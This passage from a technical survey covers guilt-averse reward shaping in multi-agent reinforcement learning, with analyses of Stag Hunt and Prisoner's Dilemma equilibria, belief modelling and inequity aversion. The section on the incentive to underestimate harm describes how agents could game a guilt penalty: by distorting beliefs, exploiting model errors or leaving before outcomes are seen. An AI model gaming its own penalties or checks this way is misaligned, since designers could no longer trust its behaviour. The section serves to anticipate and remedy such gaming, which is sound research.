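ToMAGA also counts the whole let-down, whereas Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2007 formula subtracts the part that the player could not have prevented. In the Stag Hunt, this would make no difference if φ followed the partner's actual plan, but it does with the mixed figure. Suppose φ is 33.2, the agent hunts stag and the partner hunts hare. The partner gets 30, the most a hare hunter can get, which is still 3.2 less than φ. With θ = 1, the agent's shaped reward is −3.2, so it incurs guilt toward a partner that did not cooperate. Leaving out the subtraction does not change the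 agent's choice as long as φ is the same whichever action it takes.

In ToMAGA, however, φ differs between the two actions because the agent updates its beliefs before computing φ. The economists' definition uses the expectation the partner held before play began. Suppose an agent begins an episode with b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.7, and c is 0.5 after the confidence update. If the agent hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, b₁ rises to 0.8, b₂ falls to 0.35, and φ drops from 27.6 to 15.9. The defection lowers the expectation used to judge it, so with θ = 1 the shaped reward is 14.1 instead of 2.4.

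The discount grows with confidence. At c = 0.9, the same defection leaves φ at about 3.5. At c = 1, φ is zero, so an agent that predicts its partner perfectly can betray it without penalty.

Hunting stag instead raises the expectation. These shifts can reverse which action earns more. For example, with θ = 3, c still at 0.5 and a partner that hunts hare, fixing φ at 27.6 gives the agent 0 for stag and 20 − 22.8 = −2.8 for hare, so stag is better. With updated beliefs, φ is 32.9 after stag and 15.9 after hare, so the agent gets −8.7 for stag and 20 for hare. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the penalty can make joint stag hunting the only pure equilibrium. Their argument treats φ as one number for both actions, so it applies to the algorithm only if the agent computes φ from the beliefs it held before the episode. This requires a small change to the code and no change to the other formulas.

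### More than two agents

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a four-agent game in which the agents explore an island, collect treasure for themselves and can attack a dangerous beast together. An agent counts as cooperative if it attacks the beast at least once in the episode. With four agents, each agent has to model more than what its partners believe about it, because a partner's expected payoff also depends on what that partner thinks the others will do.

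Nguyen and colleagues used a belief model from *The Minds of Many*, a 2017 paper by von der Osten, Kirley and Miller. Each agent stores one belief about every other agent, plus a table of what it thinks each of them believes about everyone else. With four agents, that is three first-order beliefs and nine second-order ones. Computing φ for one partner requires averaging over every combination of labels, of which there are 16 for four agents and more than a million for twenty. Nguyen and colleagues give the penalty formula only for two agents. The natural extension is the one economists use, which subtracts a separate penalty for each agent let down.

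Von der Osten and colleagues limit the computation by sorting agents into a few groups according to how they acted over the last ten rounds and treating each group as a single agent, which they call stereotyping. The amount of computation then depends on the number of groups instead of the number of agents. This may be good enough for predicting how a crowd will act, but it is less precise for estimating guilt, because two agents that act alike may have been promised different things, and the method gives the whole group a single expectation.

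### Replacing the labels and the payoff table

Outside a test game, an agent has no ready-made labels or table of its partner's payoffs. The labels are hard to replace. Nguyen and colleagues define a cooperative policy as one that could be part of a joint policy with the highest possible total reward, so applying the definition requires solving the game first. In practice, they wrote a simple rule for each environment, such as the one about attacking the beast.

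An agent could do without labels if it could estimate directly how much its partner expected and how much it got. Both estimates require some idea of what the partner values, and the simplest source for that is the agent's own experience. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot that shares a room with a cat. The robot learns a function Q, which estimates its own future reward from each action in each state. To estimate how the cat is faring, it imagines the same room with the two of them in each other's places and applies Q to that. It then chooses actions by a second function, which it trains toward a weighted average:

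β × (own reward + γ × own best next value) + (1 − β) × γ × best next value with places swapped

The weight β represents how selfish the robot is. The robot earns 1 for every step it stays in working order, and the robot and the cat can harm each other by colliding. A harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot, so a selfish robot benefits from harming it. Robots with a lower β took longer to learn to survive but harmed the cat less often.

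A guilt-averse agent could use the same method by setting φ to the value of the swapped state before it acts. But this value is what the agent itself would expect in the partner's position, with its own tastes, skills and knowledge. A robot that loses nothing by getting wet can't learn from its own experience that the cat minds. Bussmann and colleagues recommend the method for rewards that many agents share, such as physical harm, and acknowledge that many other rewards are particular to an agent or a task. Their robot also needed to know where the cat was even when the cat was out of sight.

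An agent can instead infer its partner's payoffs from the partner's behavior. In an early test, *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) had one agent act on another's values. The second agent earned almost as much when the first had to reconstruct those values as when it received them directly.

Reconstructing another agent's rewards is harder in richer settings, because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, describe how this affected their earlier "sympathy" framework of 2022. In that framework, a learning agent maximizes a weighted sum of its own reward and the reward it infers for another agent, with a weight that shifts according to how much each stands to gain. The inferred rewards can have any scale, so the framework multiplied them by a constant to match the scale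 of the learner's own. This correction may fail in complex settings.

Guilt depends just as much on the scale of the partner's inferred payoffs. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves the let-down unchanged, because φ and the actual payoff rise together. Doubling them doubles every let-down, which has the same effect as doubling θ. In the extreme case, an inferred reward of zero everywhere makes every let-down zero, and it is consistent with any behaviour because an agent with nothing to gain may do anything.

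To deal with scale, EMOTE goes back to using the learner's own values. Suppose the learner collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones. A neural network swaps the colours in the scene so that the learner would act in the altered scene as the other agent did in the real one. The learner then applies its own value function to the altered scene. Training rewards the network for matching the other agent's actions and for changing as little of the scene as possible, which also lets a person inspect the changes.

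Senadeera and colleagues drop Bussmann and colleagues' assumption that both agents want the same things, but they still assume that the agents want their different things about equally strongly. If the other agent cares ten times as much about red pellets as the learner does about green, the learner will underestimate the other agent's let-downs by a factor of ten. Senadeera and colleagues also assume that the other agent follows a fixed policy, so the method as it stands doesn't cover two agents that are both still learning.

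Another option is to train a neural network on recordings of many agents to predict an agent's next actions from its past behaviour. Such a network can pick up regularities that nobody programmed in, though it may predict poorly for an agent unlike any in the recordings. Because it is trained to predict actions, it may not contain a usable estimate of what an agent *expects*. A better training target is available in simulation, because an agent trained with PPO has a network that estimates its own future reward. That network's output at the start of an episode is roughly the expectation that φ is meant to capture. A designer who controls both agents could train one to predict the other's estimate, but no such output is available for human partners.

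### Inferring what kind of agent the partner is

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of types its partner might be and updates the probability of each type after every action it observes. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) uses three main types. Selfish players value only their own payoff, and altruists value everyone's equally. "Bayesian Reciprocators" value another player's payoff in proportion to how likely they think that player is to be a reciprocator too.

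Suppose Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3. Bob initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a reciprocator, a 25% chance that she is selfish and a 25% chance that she is altruistic. Players act at random 10% of the time. A reciprocator who is 50% sure of Bob would value the gift at −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and make it. If Alice keeps her money, Bob's probability that she is selfish therefore rises from 25% to about 86%.

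Now suppose Bob had the same choice first and kept his money. If Alice is a reciprocator, she would then think he is probably selfish and keep hers too. Her refusal is therefore much weaker evidence that she is selfish, and Bob should put about 66% on reciprocator and 33% on selfish. To interpret her choice, he has to work out what she believed about him, which is the kind of second-order belief that guilt requires.

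Beliefs about beliefs can nest indefinitely. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues limit this nesting by tracking what both players have seen. If Alice and Bob watched the same events, an outsider who also watched those events would reach the same conclusions, and each player can use those conclusions as a model of what the other thinks. ToMAGA's second-order belief instead simply follows the agent's own recent actions.

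The shortcut fails when the players have not seen the same thing. In simulations where players met only once but everybody watched, reciprocators coped even when more than 20% of actions were slips. But when players sometimes misperceived what had happened, selfish players won out once the error rate reached 7.5%. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also supply the list of types and everyone's payoffs in advance, so an agent will class a partner who belongs to none of the types as whichever fits best, possibly with great confidence. They suggest future agents could learn new types as they go.

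Work on modelling opponents has continued alongside this. It has produced methods for opponents who behave very erratically and proofs that, under certain conditions, an estimate will converge on an opponent's true strategy. These methods predict what the other agent will do, so even a perfect one gives only the first-order belief.

There is also some evidence that deeper models of others can be a handicap when payoffs are uncertain. Von der Osten and colleagues tested five agents harvesting a shared resource. Agents with and without second-order beliefs did exactly equally well when they knew the payoffs, but those without did better when they had to learn the payoffs from experience. A guilt-averse agent can't drop second-order beliefs, because it needs them to calculate the penalty.

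### The incentive to underestimate harm

A guilt-averse agent can reduce its penalty by doing less harm or by believing that it has done less. Economists have encountered this general problem in models where people act to avoid anxiety or disappointment. Battigalli and Dufwenberg mention such models and note that these people's choices may be inconsistent over time.

In ToMAGA's formula, φ falls to its minimum of zero, and the penalty with it, when b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. With these values, the agent believes that its partner was certain to hunt stag even though the partner was sure the agent would not, which no sensible partner would do. If the same reward signal trained both the policy and the beliefs, it would push the beliefs toward these values. The same would happen if the agent output its own estimate of the harm and training reinforced whichever outputs led to more reward.

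ToMAGA avoids this direct route because fixed rules set its beliefs. An agent with a learned belief model can get similar protection if the designer trains the model only to reduce prediction errors and keeps the shaped reward from influencing it. Suppose a partner hunts stag 60% of the time. A belief of 0.6 then has an average squared error of 0.24, and a belief of 0.3 has an error of 0.33, so training favors 0.6 even if the lower belief would reduce the agent's guilt.

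The agent can easily check b₁, but most of the penalty depends on b₂. When b₂ is 0.7, lowering b₁ from 0.6 to 0.3 only reduces φ from 27.6 to 27.3. The agent never observes what its partner was expecting, so it can test b₂ only through what the partner does next. If the partner always picks the better-paying action, any b₂ above 2/3 leads to the same correct prediction of stag. Prediction error therefore cannot distinguish between those values, even though φ ranges from 26.7 to 36 over them.

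Unbiased errors can also become one-sided once a policy starts to exploit them. If two actions would each let the partner down by 10, and the belief model estimates 6 for one and 14 for the other, the model is right on average, but the agent will choose the action estimated at 6. A policy trained to maximize shaped reward will tend to find the situations where the model underestimates harm. If the agent rarely sees the consequences in those situations, there is little data to correct the model.

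ToMAGA always receives the labels, so it cannot avoid learning the outcome. An agent that must find out for itself how its partner fared might leave before it learns the result, as people sometimes do. If the designer counts an unseen outcome as no harm, the agent can easily escape the penalty by leaving.

The formula for φ also creates a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose the partner gets 20, and the agent thinks the partner was equally likely to have expected 0 or 40. The average expectation is 20, so the penalty is zero. If the agent found out what the partner expected, it would discover a let-down of 20 half the time, for an average of 10. Finding out therefore raises its average penalty from zero to 10θ. Finding out the partner's payoff has the same effect when the payoff is the uncertain part.

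The remedy is to calculate the let-down for each possibility and average the results, which gives a penalty of 10θ whether or not the agent finds out what happened. The economists' utility function already does this. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, it gains nothing by staying ignorant, and information that arrives before it acts can only help it choose. During training, a designer can also compute the partner's payoff from the simulator's records, so that the penalty doesn't depend on what the agent chose to observe. Bussmann and colleagues' comparison robot worked this way, losing 100 points whenever it harmed the cat.

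Neither remedy stops an agent from lowering what its partner actually expects. An agent that hunts hare in every episode teaches its partner to expect hare and stop hunting stag. The two then settle on the hare equilibrium. A guilt penalty cannot remove this equilibrium when beliefs are correct, so a more accurate belief model would not help.

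## When the penalty changes which outcomes are stable

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a guilt penalty can make joint stag hunting the only pure equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. Under Observation 2 of Battigalli and Dufwenberg, joint hare hunting remains an equilibrium no matter how guilt-averse the players are. Both calculations are correct. They differ because Nguyen and colleagues hold φ, the believed expectation, constant while comparing outcomes, whereas φ must match what actually happens in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's equilibria.

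### The threshold on guilt sensitivity

Nguyen and colleagues write h for the payoff from a joint stag hunt, c for a lone hare, m for a joint hare hunt and g for an abandoned stag hunter, with h > c > m > g. (This c is a payoff and has nothing to do with ToMAGA's confidence.) In their main example the values are 40, 30, 20 and 0. Their argument requires stag to be the better choice whatever the partner does:

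if the partner hunts stag: h − θ × max(0, φ − h) > c − θ × max(0, φ − g)

if the partner hunts hare: g − θ × max(0, φ − c) > m − θ × max(0, φ − m)

The inequality for a stag-hunting partner always holds. The partner cannot expect more than 40, so the left side is 40, and the right side is at most 30.

The inequality for a hare-hunting partner is harder to satisfy. By hunting stag alone, the agent gets 0 instead of 20, while its partner gets 30 instead of 20. The agent gives up 20 to reduce the let-down by at most 10. If φ is above 30, the reduction is the full 10, so θ must exceed 20/10 = 2. If φ is between 20 and 30, hunting stag removes the whole let-down of φ − 20, so θ must exceed 20/(φ − 20). If φ is 20 or less, a joint hare hunt lets nobody down, and the agent has no guilt to avoid. Together these cases give

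θ > (m − g) / (min(φ, c) − m), valid only when φ > m

| Believed expectation φ | Let-down avoided by hunting stag | θ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| above 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 20.1 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 20 or less | 0 | no value is enough |

Nguyen and colleagues set θ to 200 in their experiment with these payoffs, so the condition held whenever φ was above 20.1. With θ at 200, the penalty for a let-down of one unit is five times the agent's payoff from a joint stag hunt.

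The penalty favours hunting stag even beside a hare hunter, which lowers the pair's total payoff from 40 to 30. This sacrifice is useful only if the partner notices it and starts to hunt stag too. Switching is in the partner's own interest once it thinks the agent will hunt stag more than two thirds of the time. One agent that meets the condition is therefore enough to rule out joint hare hunting, even if its partner has no guilt aversion.

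Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that a higher θ gives the agents a better chance of converging on stag. Their proof shows that a higher θ widens the range of φ that satisfies the condition, from above 25 at θ = 4 to above 20.1 at θ = 200. It doesn't show how often φ will be in that range, or that a learner will then reach the equilibrium. They acknowledge that agents that start with φ at or below 20 have to raise it during training. The penalty can help if one agent happens to try stag, because its partner then loses reward for hunting hare. But as long as both hunt hare, the penalty is zero and gives neither agent a reason to change.

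### Why joint hare hunting survives when beliefs are correct

*Psychological Nash equilibria under ambiguity* (De Marco, Romaniello and Roviello, 2022) describes a convenient test, originally from Geanakoplos and colleagues, for equilibria with correct beliefs. The test holds beliefs fixed at those that would be correct for a given outcome, then checks whether any player would gain by switching.

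Joint stag hunting and joint hare hunting are both stable for every θ, consistent with Observation 2. When both agents hunt hare, each expects 20 and gets 20, so neither has any guilt to avoid by switching.

The case of φ = 25 fails the test because each agent believes its partner expected 25 from a hunt that pays 20. A learning agent might well believe this for a while. But if the pair kept hunting hare, an accurate φ would fall to 20, and no θ would then be high enough. Nguyen and colleagues' result therefore describes the agents' incentives at one moment in training and does not determine where training ends.

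Guilt still affects learning when beliefs are correct, because it lowers the amount of stag hunting needed to make stag worthwhile. Suppose both agents hunt stag with probability p and know this about each other. Stag earns 40p on average, and hare earns 20 + 10p before any penalty. A partner that hunts stag expected 40p and gets 0 if the agent hunts hare. A partner that hunts hare expected 20 + 10p and gets 20. The average let-down from hunting hare is therefore 40p × p + 10p × (1 − p), or 10p + 30p², and stag is the better choice when

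30p − 20 + θ(10p + 30p²) > 0

| Guilt sensitivity θ | Stag pays more when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 200 | 1% |

A guilt penalty can therefore make stag the better choice from many more starting points, but it does not remove the hare equilibrium. The threshold stays above zero because the let-down shrinks with p.

### One run that ends in stag and one that ends in hare

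Two agents that both choose hare will switch to stag only if they do so before their expectations fall. For example, in a simplified version of ToMAGA, two identical agents have θ = 4. Each stores a value for hare, initially 20, and a value for stag, initially 15, and always picks the action with the higher value. After each round, it moves the value of the action it chose a tenth of the way toward the shaped reward.

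Each agent also stores b₂, its estimate of the probability its partner assigned to the agent hunting stag. b₂ starts at 0.8, and the agent computes φ from the value it held before the round. A partner that hunts hare expected 20 + 10b₂ but gets 20 if both hunt hare, so the agent's shaped reward from a joint hare hunt is 20 − 4 × 10b₂ = 20 − 40b₂.

After each round, b₂ moves 20% of the way toward the agent's latest action in the slow run and 50% in the fast run. The runs are otherwise identical.

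| Round | Slow run: b₂ | Shaped reward | Value of hare afterwards | Fast run: b₂ | Shaped reward | Value of hare afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −12 | 16.8 | 0.80 | −12 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −5.6 | 14.6 | 0.40 | 4 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 40 (stag) | 14.6 | 0.20 | 12 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 40 (stag) | 14.6 | 0.10 | 16 | 15.3 |

In the slow run, two rounds of guilt bring the value of hare below 15, so both agents try stag in round 3. They earn 40 each, the value of stag rises to 17.5, and they keep hunting stag. In the fast run, the value of hare falls only to about 15.2, so the agents never try stag. By then the expectation has nearly disappeared, and the penalty with it, so the value of hare climbs back toward 20.

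Nguyen and colleagues' condition holds in the slow run until the agents switch, because the required θ rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. In the fast run it holds in round 1 but fails from round 2, when the required θ is already 5.

The agents in the slow run also benefit from being identical, because they switch to stag together. If one had switched alone in round 3, it would have earned 0, its value for stag would have dropped to 13.5, and it would have gone back to hare.

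A designer could make the agents more likely to end up playing stag by starting b₂ high or making it change slowly. Both choices make the belief less accurate, but in this game the error helps because it lasts long enough to get the agents to try stag.

### Beliefs that never become certain

An agent that always stays unsure what its partner expects could rule out hare hunting permanently. De Marco and colleagues define an equilibrium for players who consider a range of possible beliefs and judge each action by its worst case. They apply it to the Bravery Game of Geanakoplos and colleagues, in which John acts boldly or timidly while his friend Anne watches. Let q be the probability that John thinks Anne assigns to his acting boldly. His payoff is 2 − q if he acts boldly and 3(1 − q) if he acts timidly, so he prefers to act boldly when q is above 1/2. With correct beliefs, always acting boldly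 and always acting timidly are both equilibria.

Now suppose John allows for an error of up to ε in q. Both payoffs fall as q rises, so the worst case is the highest q in his range. If ε is above 1/2, he prefers to be bold even when Anne correctly expects him to be timid, and the timid equilibrium disappears.

The same reasoning works in the Stag Hunt. If an agent thinks a partner who hunts hare may have believed, with probability up to ε, that the agent would hunt stag, the worst-case let-down when both hunt hare is 10ε. Joint hare hunting then stops being an equilibrium when θ is above 2/ε, which is 4 when ε is 0.5.

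But uncertainty doesn't always help. In a variant of the Bravery Game with slightly different payoffs, enough uncertainty removes both the bold and the timid equilibrium and leaves only one, in which John is bold a third of the time. *On Hurwicz Preferences in Psychological Games* (De Marco, Romaniello and Roviello, 2024) describes a game that has no equilibrium when players weigh the best case as well as the worst.

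False beliefs can also last because nothing contradicts them. In a self-confirming equilibrium, beliefs only have to fit what the players observe. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) includes this equilibrium among the solution concepts for psychological games. A partner that cares only about its own payoff will hunt hare for any b₂ below 2/3, so its behaviour alone is consistent with a φ of up to about 26.7. An agent that kept such a belief would hunt stag if θ was a little above 3. ToMAGA would not keep it, because its rule moves b₂ toward the agent's own last action.

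### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only with a large enough guilt penalty. Suppose the partner cooperates and expects 3. An agent that cooperates gets 3. An agent that defects gets 5 but leaves its partner with 3 less than expected, so its shaped reward is 5 − 3θ. Cooperation is therefore stable when θ is above 2/3. The proof of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's Observation 3 gives the same threshold by dividing the defector's gain (5 − 3) by the other player's loss (3 − 0).

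Mutual defection remains stable too. If each agent expects 1 and gets 1, neither is let down, and an agent that switched to cooperating would get 0.

Holding φ at 3 would hide this second equilibrium. If both agents defected, the partner would get 2 less than φ and the agent would earn 1 − 2θ. When θ is above 1/2, that is less than the 0 the agent would get by cooperating instead. With θ above 2/3, cooperation would look like the only equilibrium, just as stag does in Nguyen and colleagues' argument. When beliefs track behaviour, an agent with θ = 1 does better by cooperating only if both agents already cooperate more than about 38% of the time. Guilt in effect turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt, where the agents still have to reach the better equilibrium.

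### Shaping that leaves equilibria unchanged

Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number P(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′:

added reward = γ × P(s′) − P(s)

Suppose γ is 1 and an agent moves through states with potentials 0, 5 and 8 before the game ends at a potential of 0. It receives +5, then +3, then −8, for a total of 0. In general, if every ending has a potential of zero, the discounted total is −P(starting state) whatever the agent does. The additions can therefore guide an agent during the game, but they cannot make one policy better than another.

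*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this form preserves a single agent's best policy, and that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the guarantee to several agents. If the others' policies are fixed, shaping changes an agent's total reward by the same amount for each of its policies, so its best response stays the same. The game therefore keeps the same Nash equilibria.

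Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed that shaping is equivalent to starting the agents with different value estimates, which changes what they explore. They tested this in a game where two agents could take a safe reward of 9 or try to match each other's actions, receiving 10 if they matched and −10 if they did not. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time. A helpful potential raised this to 100%, and a misleading one that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero. Even the misled agents settled on the safe equilibrium, because mismatching was not an equilibrium. When Devlin and Kudenko gave a bonus of 30 for mismatching without later subtracting it, the agents learned to mismatch.

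A guilt penalty resembles that bonus because nothing later cancels it. All four outcomes of the one-shot Stag Hunt begin in the same state and end the game, so a potential-based term would add the same number to each. A guilt penalty with φ = 40 subtracts 40θ from the payoff of an agent that abandons a stag hunter and nothing from the payoff of one that joins the hunt. Nguyen and colleagues say their method differs from Devlin and Kudenko's because it depends on actions instead of states. The more important difference is that nothing later cancels the guilt penalty, which is why guilt can add a cooperative equilibrium to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

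A designer could build in a later reward that offsets the penalty by basing a potential on how much the agent believes it let others down. The potential would have to change as beliefs change, a case that Devlin and Kudenko address in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Such a term might be enough in a Stag Hunt played over many steps, where hunting stag together is already an equilibrium and the agents only need help finding it, but it could not make cooperation stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

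Another option is to change the learning rule instead of the rewards. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) presents a rule under which players explore less when they are doing well. In the long run, they spend most of their time near the equilibrium that gives the worst-off player the most. In the Stag Hunt, this is joint stag hunting, which gives the worse-off player 40 instead of 20.

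### Computing equilibria that depend on beliefs

A reader can find the pure equilibria of a small game by hand with the test described above, but larger games and random strategies require software. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues knew of no tool for psychological equilibria when they wrote *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), and built a prototype on PRISM-games, a program for checking the behaviour of systems with several agents. No newer tool seems to have appeared.

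The method relies on beliefs being correct in equilibrium. Wherever a payoff depends on what a player believes about an action, the program substitutes the actual probability of that action. It then goes through every combination of actions that the players might use with positive probability. For each combination, it looks for probabilities at which all the actions in use have equal payoffs and no unused action has a higher one. If there are several solutions, it picks the one with the highest total utility.

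The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of actions. The Stag Hunt has nine, but a two-player game with ten actions per player has more than a million. Each combination is also harder to solve than in a traditional game, because a player's utility can rise and fall in complicated ways as the probabilities change.

In one case study, a pedestrian may cross in front of a car that has the right of way. The pedestrian's fear of a fine grows with the probability of crossing. When the fear is mild, there is an equilibrium in which the pedestrian crosses half the time and the car slows down three quarters of the time. When the fear is strong, the only equilibrium is for the pedestrian to wait and the car to keep its speed. A ten-round version with 506 states took about a minute to solve.

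None of the case studies involves guilt, and the prototype has two limitations for studying it. The first is that by default it looks for the equilibrium with the highest total utility, which in the Stag Hunt is joint stag hunting. A designer who wants to know whether joint hare hunting remains an equilibrium has to request the other equilibria. The second is that in games with several stages, payoffs can depend only on beliefs about actions in the current state. Guilt depends on what the other player expected before the game began, so the program cannot yet handle guilt in a trust game where one player moves after the other. Kwiatkowska and colleagues leave games with changing beliefs to future work.

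## How belief-based penalties differ from outcome-based ones

A guilt penalty compares what the partner received with what the agent thinks it expected. Most other social terms in multi-agent learning use only payoffs, so the agent does not have to estimate what anyone believed. Many of them still have the same shape as the guilt penalty:

penalty = weight × max(0, baseline − partner's payoff)

The baseline is the payoff below which the partner counts as harmed. For guilt, it is φ, the payoff the agent believes the partner expects. Outcome-based penalties replace φ with the agent's own payoff, the partner's prospects at the start, or the payoff the partner would have received if the agent had acted differently.

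### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal payoffs. For two players with payoffs r_i and r_j, player i's utility is

u_i = r_i − α × max(0, r_j − r_i) − β × max(0, r_i − r_j)

Here α is how much the player dislikes being behind, and β is how much they dislike being ahead. With more than two players, the formula averages the payoff gaps over all the other players. The β term has the general form of the penalty above, with the agent's own payoff as the baseline.

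Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) applied this formula to deep reinforcement learning in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They call the dislike of being ahead "guilt" and the dislike of being behind "envy", although neither depends on what anyone expected. Agents in a long game rarely earn their rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards count for less. If rewards keep 90% of their value from one step to the next, an agent that has just eaten an apple on each of two successive steps has a total of 1.9, and one that worked for the group during those steps has 0.

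Groups of five agents trained in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

Disliking being ahead helped in Cleanup, where two of the five agents consistently cleaned and the group earned far more than ordinary learners did. An agent that was ahead could reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this produced apples for the others. Disliking being behind did not help in Cleanup, but it did in Harvest. A single agent with this trait made the group's harvesting sustainable by fining agents that took too much, although the fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

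The benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because a selfish agent loses reward long before the apples run out. They also acknowledge that others can easily exploit agents that dislike being ahead, so most of the group must share the trait. The agents also respond to outcomes instead of predictions, which causes problems when luck matters a lot.

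### How inequity aversion has fared since

Inequity aversion has done less well in recent experiments. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) used it as a baseline in four-agent versions of both games, with some agents always starting closer to the apples. The inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in Cleanup and learned only a little in Harvest. Their rewards in Harvest were low but the most equal of the seven methods tested, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087 (zero means perfect equality). Kim and Sycara give the formula without running totals, which may explain part of the difference from the 2018 results.

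Inequity aversion can also backfire when agents have unequal opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, ran Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. The low earners fell behind however well they behaved, and the resulting penalty was so large that they stopped moving. The high earners then collected the remaining apples. With a related fairness term, the low earners learned to target the high earners with a beam that removes an agent from play for 25 steps, because this narrowed the gap.

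Demir and colleagues' remedy is to measure each agent's running total against that agent's own range:

(current total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

They illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom serves an extra five years because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, the first serves 1 year and the second serves 6. The first prisoner's possible sentences run from 0 to 3 years and the second's from 5 to 8, so each prisoner's sentence is two thirds of the way from worst to best, and neither counts as ahead. A guilt penalty makes a similar adjustment automatically, because a partner that always earns less also expects less.

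*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) found a different problem in Cleanup. An agent that has just eaten an apple is ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. When the agents could see each other's true rewards and had a large penalty for being ahead, they stopped eating altogether. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents almost stopped harvesting or kept fining one another, and the group's average total was −1,935.

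Inequity aversion worked much better in Cleanup when Mohamed and colleagues added an estimate of each agent's future rewards. Each of the five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) similarly criticises inequity-averse agents for their "backward views" and applies its social preference to expected future rewards. This makes both methods more like a guilt penalty, which also uses expected payoffs, but they use the agent's own expectations rather than its partner's.

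### Prosocial rewards

A prosocial agent values its partner's payoff directly. The general form of the reward used by Peysakhovich and Lerer is

shaped reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

They prove that raising w for either agent makes a pair more likely to end up hunting stag, and that one prosocial agent with w above a certain value is enough to make joint stag hunting the only stable outcome. With the payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0 used throughout, this value is 2/3, because an agent whose partner hunts hare scores 30w for hunting stag and 20 for hunting hare.

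A prosocial reward creates the same incentive whatever the partner expects, so it can remove the hare equilibrium, which a guilt penalty cannot do when beliefs are correct. But an agent with a w high enough to do this gives up 20 so that its partner can gain 10. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly limit w to 1/2, at which an agent makes a sacrifice only if it raises the pair's total payoff.

One prosocial agent has less influence in a larger group. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's five-player experiments, making the central agent of a star-shaped network prosocial helped a great deal. When every agent played with every other, even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference. The same was true of a game in which everyone's reward depended on the player who put in the least effort.

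The prosocial formula also gives no weight to how the agents share the rewards. Mohamed and colleagues' most productive Cleanup group used a prosocial term and collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse group that looked ahead collected about 12% less but shared both the work and the apples.

### Penalties for leaving others worse off

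*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes account of what others can still achieve after it has finished. In the basic version, the agent receives a bonus at the end of its task:

bonus = γ × k × V(s′)

V(s′) is the reward others can expect from s′, the state in which the agent leaves the world. If the agent is unsure who the others are or what they want, V(s′) is an average over the possibilities. The "caring coefficient" k sets how much weight V(s′) gets.

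The basic version rewards helping as well as avoiding harm. To reward only the avoidance of harm, Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the agent's starting state. This equals V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′)). V(s₀) is constant, and the subtracted term is a penalty of the general shape, with the others' prospects at the start as the baseline.

In one experiment, two agents must each make a box in a factory that has only one key. The second agent follows a fixed routine, and the first learns with different values of k:

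| Caring coefficient k | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 1/90 to 1 | returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once k exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so above k = 1 the first agent gives up its place in the queue even though the total reward doesn't improve.

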